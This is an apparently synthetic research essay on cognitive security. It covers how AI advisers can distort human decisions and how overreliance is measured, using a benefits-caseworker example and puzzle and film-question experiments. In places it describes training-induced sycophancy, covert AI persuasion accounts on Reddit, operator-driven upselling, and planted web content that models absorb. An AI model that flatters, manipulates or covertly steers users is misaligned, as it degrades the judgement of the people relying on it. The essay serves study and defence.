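# Cognitive security for human–AI systems: how AI can degrade human judgement, how to measure it and how to defend against it

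## What cognitive security means when people decide with AI

Cognitive security means protecting people's ability to form beliefs and make decisions from hazardous outside influence. The term comes from military thinking about propaganda and psychological operations. Researchers now also apply it to AI systems, especially chatbots that people consult about health, money and work. They study how AI systems can manipulate people and why people accept AI answers they could have checked, and they look for defences in software, training and law.

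A 60-year-old man who was worried about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride out of his diet. He then spent three months replacing salt with sodium bromide he had bought online. He ended up in an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations caused by bromide poisoning, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* reports that the doctors who published the case as *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) could not verify what ChatGPT had told him. We therefore can't tell how much the chatbot misled him and how much he misread its answer.

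The outline of the case is still clear enough to be useful. The man chose to ask the AI, and nobody was trying to harm him. Any pharmacist could have corrected him during those three months, and he probably did worse than he would have done without AI. Whether this was a failure of cognitive security depends on whose definition one uses.

### Four definitions, tried on the bromide case

In *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area*, AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt (jsteinhardt, 2026) defines cognitive security as people's ability "to maintain control over their beliefs and actions". He is concerned about AI that can argue people into arbitrary positions, conversations in which people lose touch with reality, and blackmail or very convincing fakes. In one of his examples, scammers used live deepfaked video to impersonate the chief financial officer and other staff of the engineering firm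 Arup on a call, and an employee wired them $25.6 million in 15 transactions. That employee can easily be said to have lost control of his actions to the scammers. It is less clear whether the man with the bromide lost control, since he formed a plan and carried it out. He did so only if acting on a false answer counts as losing control.

The paper *Position: AI Development Should Prioritize Cognitive Security*, from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, defines cognitive security as the protection of human cognitive processes from hazardous influence. This definition covers the bromide case, since an influence can be hazardous even if nobody intended it. But somebody has to decide which influences are hazardous, because influence can also help people, as when a doctor frightens a smoker into quitting.

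In *Rethinking Cognitive Security in the Age of Generative AI*, Yin and Heng explain the word "processes" by comparing a belief to the final draft of a document and the process behind it to the document's version history. The attacks that worry them change how people weigh evidence in general, whereas old-fashioned propaganda gives people a false belief.

*Cognitive Security*, by Ask and colleagues, gives the broadest definition. It describes "trusted boundaries" that keep unauthorised influence or access away from "cognitive assets", which include individual minds, nervous systems, organisations' decision-making structures and AI systems. Yet on a plain reading the definition leaves out the bromide case, because the man invited the influence. The word "unauthorised" suits computers, where an administrator grants permissions, but people consult a source without knowing what it will tell them,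 so it is unclear what they have authorised. Including AI systems also brings in a separate subject, the protection of an AI's own reasoning. *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for instance, catalogues reasoning failures inside language models.

*Behavioral Outcomes of Human Cognitive Security within an Integrative Modeling Framework* (Allred, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines cognitive security in terms an experimenter can observe. It is the degree to which people use true and constructive information, over other information, to reach judgements and decisions in line with the truth. The definition includes "constructive" because true statements can mislead (this is called paltering). A person is secure to the extent that good information influences them and bad information does not, so someone who believes nothing also scores badly. The man with the bromide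 was clearly not secure by this definition, regardless of who was at fault.

They back the definition with a mathematical model. A person holds a prior probability for each possible answer h to the question "how true is this statement?", on a scale from 1 to 6. New information changes these by Bayes' rule:

posterior(h) ∝ prior(h) × likelihood(information given h)

In the model, people have limited attention and give more of it to some values of h than to others, which skews the likelihood. People tend to rate a statement as truer after hearing it repeatedly, which is known as the illusory truth effect. To reproduce it, the team tilted the likelihood towards "true" and used each posterior as the next prior. The simulated ratings rose with repetition much as they do in experiments (R² = 0.86). The belief keeps shifting without any new evidence, and a long conversation with an agreeable chatbot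 might have the same effect. A second stage of the model turns probabilities into actions according to what the person stands to gain or lose, so someone can judge a claim correctly and still act badly on it.

This last definition is the most practical for anyone who has to show that a decision is protected, because it can be scored. It is much less useful where truth is not the main issue. Whether to leave a partner or change religion has no answer that can be marked correct, and a chatbot that pushed someone into either could do serious harm without saying anything false. Such cases have to be described in the vaguer terms of hazardous influence or control.

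### From information warfare to chatbots

Rand Waltzman, an information scientist at the RAND Corporation, proposed a Center for Cognitive Security in 2015 and made the case for it to US senators in 2017, in testimony printed in *Senate Hearing 115-426*. He compared an ordinary denial-of-service attack, which overloads a server with empty messages until it fails, with an incident on Twitter in December 2011. Opponents of the Russian government were organising a demonstration through a hashtag, and government supporters flooded it with automated junk at ten tweets per second. The servers kept running and the flood broke none of Twitter's rules, but people could no longer find the instructions for the demonstration. Waltzman argued that in computer security, deceiving people matters because it is a way into a machine, whereas cognitive security deals with attacks whose goal is to influence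 large groups of people.

NATO circles developed the idea of "cognitive warfare", in which an enemy exploits how people think. Catena, Ditrych and Kovalčíková (2025), in *Smoke and Mirrors*, present cognitive security as its defensive counterpart and urge the European Union to adopt it, mostly with Russia in mind. Buzzell (2023), in *The Ethics of Cognitive Security*, borrows the strategist Rogers's distinction between information warfare, a contest over particular facts, and cognitive warfare, a contest over the context in which people make sense of facts. This difference is one reason fact-checking does little against cognitive warfare.

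The concept carried over easily to AI safety. Yin and Heng, who direct a task force on the subject at Stanford, begin with a Pentagon programme for cognitive warfare and soon turn to companion chatbots and hospital patients with "AI psychosis", delusions that develop in long chatbot conversations. In May 2026 Steinhardt argued that AI safety researchers should treat cognitive security as a separate cause. Most victims so far have been children, old people or people with mental illness, but he expects more people to become vulnerable as models improve, in the worst case everyone. Governments would like to control citizens, developers want engagement and advertisers want sales, so all have a reason to exploit any weakness. Steinhardt also sees a political opportunity, because child-safety campaigners already have influence in the United States and the outside evaluations that would protect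 children would later protect adults.

The incentives are real, but the forecast is less well supported. Steinhardt takes the Arup case as a sign that healthy adults are vulnerable too, because the employee was an ordinary finance professional. But human criminals with good video software deceived that employee, so his case is little evidence of what a chatbot does to its own user. Grouping the two together does show how much the term's meaning has changed in ten years. Waltzman wanted to defend populations against an enemy, while much of the current work concerns one person and a product that person chose to use.

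### Relying on AI, and being moved by it

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what the machine misses, instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists were using the term by the 1990s. In a recent example, West Midlands Police wanted fans of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv banned from a match in Birmingham, and the force's intelligence on them cited an earlier game against West Ham that never took place. The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026) reports the chief constable's admission that the game came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Checking a fixture list would have exposed the error. According to Police Professional's *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*, the inspectorate also found weak command, poor record keeping and confirmation bias, which makes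 an invented match easier to miss when it supports what the reader already thinks.

Cognitive offloading is more benign: a person deliberately hands over a limited task, such as arithmetic to a calculator, but stays in charge of the problem. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, contrast this with cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts an AI system's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny. In their experiments, people's accuracy rose when a chatbot was right and fell when it was wrong, which they interpret as the mark of surrender. But surrender is hard to identify from the outside, because someone who thought about a wrong answer and found it convincing gives the same response as someone who accepted it without thinking.

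Trust is also easy to confuse with reliance. Trust is an attitude, which researchers can ask about in a questionnaire, whereas reliance is the behaviour of acting on the output. A clerk may distrust a system but approve its suggestions because checking takes too long, and an enthusiast may rate it highly but still do important calculations by hand. The two are related, and in Shaw and Nave's studies people with more trust in AI surrendered more often. But the bromide harmed the man because he ate it, regardless of how much he would have said he trusted ChatGPT, and a defence that only lowers stated trust may leave decisions unchanged.

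Influence ranges from harmless to harmful, with few clear boundaries between its kinds. Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing a belief or behaviour, including through good evidence. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example through invented urgency or guilt, though testing models for it requires a stricter definition. Deception means causing someone to believe something false. It often serves manipulation, but either can occur without the other. A manipulator can, for example, frighten someone using only true statements. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without forbidding any option or changing what it costs, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension by default and lets them leave. Buzzell mentions a nudge that social networks can use against fake news, which is to prompt users to think about accuracy before they share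 a story. Users then share fewer dubious stories, although nobody has given them a reason to doubt any particular one. The prompt could be seen as either bypassing their reasoning or encouraging them to use it.

Chat models can pick up manipulative habits with nobody intending it, because of how developers train them. A developer first trains a model to predict text. People then compare pairs of its answers and mark the one they prefer. From these comparisons the developer fits a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. In the usual version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

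1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

so equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means that A wins about 88% of the time. The developer then adjusts the chat model until its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Truth appears nowhere in the formula. Raters mostly do prefer true answers, which is why the method works as well as it does, but they also like agreement and a confident tone, and the training rewards those too. The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Developers now add other signals, such as automatic checks on mathematics and code. Advice about a diet or a marriage is much harder to check that way.

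### The argument over the word "security"

Yin and Heng chose the term "security" over cognitive liberty, cognitive safety and mental privacy because it allows for people who build or adapt these technologies with malicious intent. They also liked the engineer's habit of continually looking for weaknesses and repairing them. They argue that victims may not notice an attack because it targets the faculties they would use to notice it. Their example is an experiment in which researchers from the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum for four months. The accounts posted more than 1,000 comments under invented life stories, which the AI matched to what it could infer about the people it was answering. They outscored nearly all human commenters on the forum's own measure of persuasion, which counts how often users say a comment changed their view. That is weaker evidence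 than a lasting change of belief, but nobody detected the accounts. If victims cannot notice manipulation, asking them whether they feel manipulated is a poor test, and somebody has to compare their decisions with an outside standard.

One objection to the idea of control is that people take their beliefs from parents, friends, newspapers and advertisements and seldom check them, so AI can hardly take away control they never had. This is a problem for Steinhardt's wording more than for his concern, because people can lose some control without ever having had full control, just as a neighbour's camera reduces privacy that was never complete. The objection also suggests a more modest standard, that people should know when something is trying to change their minds and should have agreed to it. The Zurich experiment plainly fails that standard, but the standard misses the bromide case because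 ChatGPT was not trying to change anyone's mind.

Much of the harm has no attacker. Huang and Zhu (2023), in *An Introduction of System-Scientific Approaches to Cognitive Security*, reserve "cognitive security" for defence against attacks that exploit human weaknesses, and use "cognitive reliability" for keeping a system of people and machines working through ordinary error and disturbance. The bromide case and the invented football match would not be security matters under these definitions. The distinction matters because attackers adapt to how the target responds, so a warning label that catches most honest mistakes may be useless against someone who has read it. Sycophancy falls between the two. Nobody aims it at a particular user, but it isn't random either, because training has pushed the model towards whatever people approve of. The result can look a lot like the work of an adversary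 who has studied them. It is therefore probably safer to test chatbots with a security mindset even when nobody wishes the user harm.

The objection that protection can turn into control is the hardest to answer. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security* (2026) warned that whoever maps the layer of the mind beneath conscious reasoning "gets power over behavior". A good simulation of how people respond to AI influence, even if built for testing, would also help a company to influence them, though a company with millions of users can already experiment on them. Governments are the larger worry. *The Future of Cognitive Security as the new SIXTH Domain Battleground*, an essay from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, concedes that very restrictive measures can undermine what they are meant to protect.

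Buzzell asks "whose security, and from what?" and thinks that a broad answer risks authoritarianism. He still uses the word "security" because it marks the point at which a weakness in how people come to know things calls for an institution to act. He largely rejects the charge that defensive measures must be objectionably paternalistic, and worries more about clumsy protection that destroys trust. During the COVID-19 pandemic, at least two large platforms temporarily suppressed all posts probing the origin of the virus, which gave real evidence to people who were already alleging censorship. He thinks governments should ask what a healthy information environment needs before they decide which content to remove. An employer who adds a checking step to an AI tool and tells the staff why is in a far easier position than a platform that filters by secret rules, because the staff can see the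 step and challenge it.

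## Listing how a decision could be distorted, and by whom

Before adding a checking step, an employer has to know which errors it should catch. One way to find out is to write down how people make a single decision and ask at each point what could distort it and who would gain.

In an invented example, Ruth, a caseworker at a benefits office, has to decide whether Daniel, a self-employed delivery driver, qualifies for help with his rent. An AI assistant reads his bank statements and the policy manual, then writes a one-page summary that ends with a recommendation. Ruth can accept or overrule it, and her name goes on the decision letter. Under the rules, Daniel's income is his profit after fuel and van costs, but the assistant has added up his takings and recommends refusal.

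Ruth has to gather the facts, weigh them against the rules, decide whether she knows enough to settle the claim, and act. She also has to stay able to do all this without the assistant, which may be wrong or unavailable next time. Offices probably neglect the step of deciding whether she knows enough. Ruth could leave the claim open and ask Daniel for his fuel receipts, but a tidy page with a recommendation at the bottom makes the claim look ready to settle.

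Removing the assistant would not make Daniel safe, because Ruth can also make mistakes on her own. *Helping the Helpers* evaluated a chatbot for caseworkers who handle American programmes such as Medicaid, through a randomised trial and a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. The chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by 40% on average, with the largest gains on the hardest cases. A fair assessment would therefore compare Ruth's decisions with the assistant to those she would have made alone.

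### Where the distortion comes from

Nobody intended the error in Daniel's income. Language models write errors like this as confidently as everything else, and make them often enough to plan for. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026) cites a check of research proposals that a leading model drafted without access to the literature, in which 44.5% of the references were fabricated. It also cites an audit in which physicians judged 5–13% of public chatbots' answers to patients' questions unsafe. Many errors in summaries are less obvious than an invented reference. *CogSLLaM* (Mator, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) lists dropped caveats, missing numbers and narrow findings presented as general ones. Ruth would find an omission harder to catch than a false statement, because there is nothing on the page for her to look up.

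The assistant's training is another source of distortion, since it rewards answers that users like. If Ruth types that she suspects undeclared income, the assistant may favour that conclusion. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), more of novices' wrong beliefs became neutral or correct with a less sycophantic chatbot than with a more sycophantic one.

The operator may also have something to sell. If the company behind the assistant charges for an identity check, the assistant could call Daniel's papers "unverified" and add that most offices run the check in such cases. Mator and colleagues give a similar example, in which a chatbot recommends a premium security plan by saying that most people in the user's position choose it, that experts advise acting early and that delay could leave the user exposed. An operator that earns money from use has a motive to keep Ruth asking the assistant when she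 could open the manual. Rickli and Knappe, in *How AI-era disinformation targets both human and machine cognition*, want regulation to change such incentives, because digital platforms tend to put engagement before accuracy.

If the assistant draws on public web pages, an outsider who wants certain claims approved may not need access to the office's computers. Rickli and Knappe warn that people can plant deceptive content for models to absorb. They also warn that models may give prominence to false material on topics with little credible information, and an obscure housing rule is such a topic.

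*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested whether six models would recognise bad evidence, in over one million trials. In one set-up, several sources disagreed and one of them backed its claim with an impossibly narrow confidence interval. The models reliably detected fabricated statistics in isolation, but treated them as valid when they had to combine several sources. Some even flagged the fabrication in their reasoning and endorsed the source anyway. An office that tested its assistant on one document at a time could therefore miss this weakness.

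Finally, Ruth may be looking for confirmation. She has seen three false claims this week, so she asks the assistant for signs that Daniel is hiding work. It finds a £300 deposit, which was a loan from his sister. The assistant has answered truthfully, and a model with no tendency to flatter would have found the same deposit, so the problem lies in what she asked.

The table sets these sources against the stages of Daniel's claim. A real office would fill it in together with the people who do the work.

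| Source | Gathering facts | Weighing them | Knowing enough | Acting | Keeping the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended error | The summary gives takings as income | A neat calculation uses the wrong figure | The summary never mentions the missing receipts | Ruth sends a wrong refusal | Ruth stops working out profit herself |
| Training to please | The assistant plays down facts that contradict her | It agrees with her first impression | It tells her the file looks complete | It praises a hasty decision | She never hears that she was wrong |
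| Operator's profit | Paid services come first in the list | Ordinary papers look suspicious | She buys a check she doesn't need | "Accept" is the easiest button to press | The office can't work without the subscription |
| Planted content | A false rule enters the summary | Several copies of it look like agreement | The question seems settled | She approves claims that break the real rule | She learns a rule that doesn't exist |
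| Ruth's own suspicion | She asks only for signs of fraud | She reads a loan as wages | She stops at the first match | She refuses Daniel | She practises the same mistake |

The same symptom can appear in several rows. A wrong income figure might come from a careless summary, a planted page or a leading question, and a more accurate model would fix only some of these. A wrong refusal is also more likely to come to light than a wrong approval, because Daniel will probably complain about a refusal and nobody complains about an approval.

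### Ready-made lists

Computer security teams traditionally protect confidentiality (only the right people can read the data), integrity (nobody tampers with it) and availability (the system works when people need it). *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (Aydin, 2025) adds trust and autonomy. Trust means justified confidence in what the AI claims, so Ruth should be able to trace the income figure to a bank statement. Autonomy means she still makes her own judgement. The additions are useful because the assistant could meet all three older goals and still get Daniel's claim wrong.

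Aydin also lists seven weaknesses in AI reasoning. They include invented authorities, gradual corruption over a long conversation, and false claims in the supplied material that the model takes as fact. Each gets a risk score:

inherent risk = E × I × κ, rescaled to run from 0 to 10

residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − η)

E is the share of attacks that succeed, I is their impact, and κ adjusts for differences between models. η is the proportion by which a defence cuts the attacks' success rate, and it is negative when the defence raises that rate. For false claims in the supplied material, the inherent risk was 5.21 and the median η was −0.32, so the residual risk was higher, at 6.87. The defence was a prompt that told the model to verify, and it increased errors by 135% on one type of model. An office that adds "check your sources" to its assistant's instructions should therefore test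 whether the addition helps.

These figures come from 12,180 trials on seven kinds of AI model, but the scores are less reliable than they look. Aydin sets I to 1 for every weakness, so the amount of harm doesn't affect the ranking. The rescaling also gives the lowest-scoring weakness a zero, however dangerous it is. As a result, attacks that talk a model into a false role received an inherent risk of 0, even though they succeeded about 22% of the time. Aydin describes his proposed bands for deciding whether to deploy a system as "illustration only". A separate study with 151 people tested whether a short lesson improved their decisions, but its results aren't included in the scores, which don't measure whether someone like Ruth keeps her autonomy.

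CogSLLaM, from the American defence contractor Leidos, sorts threats by what is wrong with the text. An informational threat is a false or flawed claim, such as the claim about Daniel's income. A semantic threat comes from the wording, such as "failed to disclose his receipts", which suggests guilt in a way that "did not enclose" would not. A stylistic threat is formatting that makes something seem more important than it is, such as a bold "OVER LIMIT" at the top of the page.

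Mator and colleagues propose software that would extract the claims from the summary and its sources, map which claims support or attack which, and compare the two maps. In their example, a summary reports a "widespread" intrusion campaign against American energy infrastructure when the sources show unauthorised access at only two regional utilities. The software would flag the exaggeration. The paper offers a taxonomy and a design, and the team has planned studies with people but not yet run them. The categories fit what Ruth sees on her screen, but they don't cover her leading question or her fading knowledge of the rules.

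Fan, Zhang and Yuan's *Position: Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis* (2025) starts from the person. The three searched 9,275 papers about attacks on AI and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors. They then modelled a user whose reliance changes from case to case:

new reliance = α × old reliance + (1 − α) × latest assessment

The user's latest assessment of the AI depends on how well it did last time, and on factors such as the user's self-confidence and time pressure. If the assessment is above a threshold, the user accepts the AI's answer; otherwise the user decides alone. Constant interference therefore tends to fail, because the user stops relying on the AI. A long run of good answers is riskier, because the user may then accept a bad one. In the simulation, more frequent attacks did not always do more damage.

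No people took part, and the model assumes that the user notices poor performance immediately. That is reasonable for a driver whose car speeds up at a stop sign, but in a benefits office a wrong refusal may surface months later on appeal, if at all. Ruth's reliance could therefore keep rising while the assistant gets worse. The model also assumes that attacks never mislead the human's own judgement, so it excludes the case where Ruth is misled by a planted page she finds herself.

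*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) is more useful on the stage of acting. It covers software agents that can change things by themselves, and sorts attacks by whether they target the agent's instructions, the evidence, the authority people have given it, or the understanding of its human supervisors. Dykstra warns that when supervisors lack the information to supervise properly, human oversight becomes "an accountability ritual rather than a security mechanism". Ruth would be performing that ritual if she had to approve forty recommendations a day at a minute each. Dykstra also distrusts evidence that comes from the same process as the conclusion. The assistant's explanation of why Daniel is over the limit would be such evidence, so Ruth also needs the bank statements.

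Dykstra offers concepts without data, Aydin reports experiments on models, and Fan and colleagues provide a literature count and a simulation. None of the four frameworks measures how often its listed threats lead people to wrong decisions, so an office should use them as prompts for its own table, not as a ranking of its risks.

### Whether Ruth would notice

Ruth may not notice these distortions. Maynard (2026) argues in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* that the cues people use to judge speakers may not work for chatbots. A colleague who explains a complicated rule fluently has probably learned it, and one with nothing to gain is more likely to be honest. A language model is fluent on every subject and has no stake of its own. Maynard calls such traits "honest non-signals". The model really has them, but they don't help Ruth judge whether the income figure is right. People discount advertisements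 because they can see that somebody wants to sell them something. Ruth sees no such motive in the assistant, even if the company behind it has products to sell.

Some evidence fits the point about disinterest. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) cites findings that people are less careful with AI sources that seem familiar or neutral, particularly when they distrust the human alternatives. But Maynard says nobody has directly tested his hypothesis. He expects the effect to be weaker when people have been warned, know the subject, compare sources or get clear feedback about errors. Ruth knows her subject, but she seldom learns which of her decisions were wrong.

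Research on epistemic vigilance, the ability to judge whether to believe what others communicate, is more encouraging. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) compare it to walking through a crowd. People trust strangers not to bump into them, but keep half an eye on where everyone is going and pay closer attention when someone behaves oddly. They think people may assess whether a message is trustworthy while still working out what it means.

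The main evidence against this came from psychology experiments by Gilbert and colleagues. They showed people statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal "true" or "false". People who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, which suggested that the mind believes first and checks later. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic belief disappeared. This helps Daniel as long as Ruth cares about his claim, but by the fortieth file of the day she may have little interest in his van costs.

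The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* that most attempts at mass persuasion fail. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees that people are less gullible than is often thought, but doubts his conclusion that deception is therefore rare and mostly unsuccessful. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) also gives a reason not to rely on people's vigilance alone.

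Kubsch has the best answer to Mercier. A human speaker's confidence is informative because people who are confidently wrong lose their reputation. Training gives a model the confident manner without that penalty, so even if people's vigilance works as well as ever, they may have little evidence for judging the source. They can still judge the content against what they already know. The argument is theoretical, and Kubsch notes that nobody has yet measured this kind of vigilance when an AI is confidently wrong.

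Two studies support the emphasis on content. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) found that whether people attributed a text to AI seemed irrelevant to whether it misled them. They also often misjudged the source, identifying accurate AI text as AI-generated 69.7% of the time but pseudoscientific AI text only 48.5% of the time. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted the chatbot more did worse when its answer was wrong, while digital literacy helped. The benefit of digital literacy is some evidence against Maynard's speculation that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable, though digital literacy is only one kind of sophistication.

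Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, expects people to trust models less if made-up facts poison them. That is plausible where people find out about the errors, which raises the problem of slow appeals again. Maynard seems right that fluency and an apparent lack of self-interest are poor guides to an AI system's accuracy, but "bypassing" vigilance is too strong a term when people can still check the content.

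For each entry in the table, the office should ask what Ruth already knows that would clash with the error. After ten years of handling drivers' claims, she might see at once that Daniel's income is too high for one man and a van. But nothing she knows would contradict a false rule about a benefit she has never handled. She would have to look it up in the manual, ask a colleague or leave the claim open, and the office has to give her time to do so.

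## Testing whether people accept wrong AI advice

Ruth may not check the assistant's recommendations even when she has time. To find out, the office could put wrong recommendations into some of the assistant's summaries, let caseworkers overrule them as usual, and give the same claims to other caseworkers who have no assistant. Most experiments on overreliance follow roughly this plan.

Following a good adviser is rational, so researchers plant errors to find out whether people check the advice. If the assistant is right on 95% of claims and Ruth accepts everything, she will be right on 95% too, and researchers can't tell from her record whether she checked any of them. A careful caseworker and a careless one give different answers only when the advice is wrong. Researchers need the group without an assistant because some people would have made the same mistake alone. Accepting wrong advice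 counts as overreliance only if the person could have done better by checking it or deciding unaided.

### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave used seven puzzles in which a wrong answer comes to mind first. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 by itself. The ball actually costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. Such puzzles are suitable for testing whether people accept wrong advice because anyone who can add can check the chatbot's answer.

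In Study 1, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 had ChatGPT (the GPT-4o model) on the same screen, to use or ignore. Hidden prompts made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation either way. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right on puzzles where it was right and 31.5% where it was wrong. They didn't consult it on almost half of the puzzles, which are included in these scores. When they did consult it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

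The 79.8% figure overstates the damage, because many people would have given the planted wrong answer without the chatbot. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a safer measure, because it is relative to people working alone, who also made those mistakes.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, and those who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Nave says that surrendering to the AI makes sense when it is right, but he stresses that people with wrong advice ended up worse off than with no AI, and more confident.

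Study 2 gave 228 of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Study 3 paid 238 of its 450 participants 20 cents for each correct answer, plus an entry in a $20 lottery, and told them after each puzzle whether their answer was correct. All participants in both studies could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, which measured their unaided performance. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

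| Condition | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9 | 80.0 | 20.4 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 32.6 | 71.3 | 12.1 |
| Study 3, no bonus or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Study 3, bonus and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

For Study 2, the two chatbot columns include only people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, so the chatbot's effects look larger in that study than in the others.

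Time pressure lowered accuracy, but people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the timer (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). The timer seems to have made those who rejected the wrong answers less accurate. When people under time pressure consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer, they rejected it but still answered incorrectly in 13.8% of cases, and rejected it and answered correctly in only 6.2%. Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer, which may explain part of this.

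The bonus and feedback helped more. People overrode 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, up from 20.0%, and followed slightly more of the right ones, so they had become better at telling them apart. But they still did nearly 19 points worse with wrong advice than without the chatbot. This gap was wider than among people with no bonus or feedback, because motivated people could solve more of the puzzles themselves, so wrong advice made them miss more that they would otherwise have got right.

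Other traits besides trust in AI also mattered. Across all 1,372 participants, people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat less affected by whether the chatbot was right, as were people who did well on a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. But in Study 2, fluid intelligence did not predict whether people followed the chatbot once they had asked it, so it was not a dependable protection.

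### Giving up on "I don't know"

Ruth can also leave a claim open, an option that Shaw and Nave did not measure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this option with 3,132 people. Participants were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Few people write about such details online, so language models have little training data on them, and the model in these experiments (Step 3.5 Flash) almost always answered incorrectly.

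In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the team repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. In the repeat, the rate of "I don't know" and other refusals was 44% without AI and 3% with it.

The remaining three experiments tested whether money would restore people's willingness to decline questions. Half of the participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering paid only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. In the second of these experiments, every question came with a reminder of the payments. People with stakes asked the AI less often than people without them (4.53 times in six questions, compared with 5.27) and gave more correct answers (16%, compared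 with 11%). They also declined more often (8% of the time, compared with 2%), but still far less than people who had the same stakes and no AI, who declined 41% of the time.

In the last experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, as AI summaries do in search engines, and had nearly the same effect. People who saw it declined 1% of the time without stakes and 7% with them, compared with 35% and 39% for people who saw no advice. On these figures, participants with stakes lost about 6.5 cents per question when they saw the advice and less than one cent when they didn't.

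AI did not weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline in any of the three experiments, although Marcoccia and colleagues had expected it to. Where money made a difference, it added a few percentage points whether or not people had AI, and the much larger effect of AI remained. The researchers conclude that AI changes people's willingness to suspend judgement, not their ability to do so.

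They also argue that the drop in refusals cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was bad, but whether delegation is sensible depends on what people know at the time. Nobody had told the participants that this AI was bad at film details, and someone who has had good answers about films from other chatbots has some reason to trust a new one. The puzzles are stronger evidence of carelessness, since people could have checked those answers with simple arithmetic.

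The film questions do show that the advice displaced knowledge people already had. When no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, while people with it answered 9.2% correctly. If people had used the advice only when they didn't know the answer, the share of correct answers would not have fallen. In the one experiment that measured confidence, AI advice raised it from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 when no money was at stake. This suggests that a wrong recommendation could stop Ruth from feeling that she needs to ask Daniel for his fuel receipts.

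### Learning that an adviser is bad

Shaw and Nave introduced the bonus and the feedback together, so their third study cannot show which one helped. The film experiments suggest that money alone helps a little. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback.

In their first experiment, 123 students answered questions about physics, probability and similar subjects, then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation, so those in the last group knew the model had been wrong all four times. Even so, 61% of them adopted its answer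 in the fifth conversation, compared with 95% of those whose model had always been right. The team had picked a question each student was unsure about, and estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

Across the four experiments, whether people accepted the assistant's advice depended heavily on feedback. With feedback, they accepted advice from a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and from a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without it, they did so 38% and 48% of the time, respectively, and the researchers treat the two assistants as equally persuasive. People relied heavily on the assistant from the beginning and pulled back only when they saw it make mistakes, rather than starting out wary and gradually coming to trust a good one. They did this even though the instructions had warned them that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically.

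Unlike an ordinary assistant that makes an honest mistake, these advisers were trying to persuade, so the rates may overstate how often people accept everyday errors. But the result about feedback matters a great deal for the benefits office, because Ruth seldom learns which of her decisions were wrong, which makes her situation closer to that of the people who got no feedback.

### Whether expertise protects

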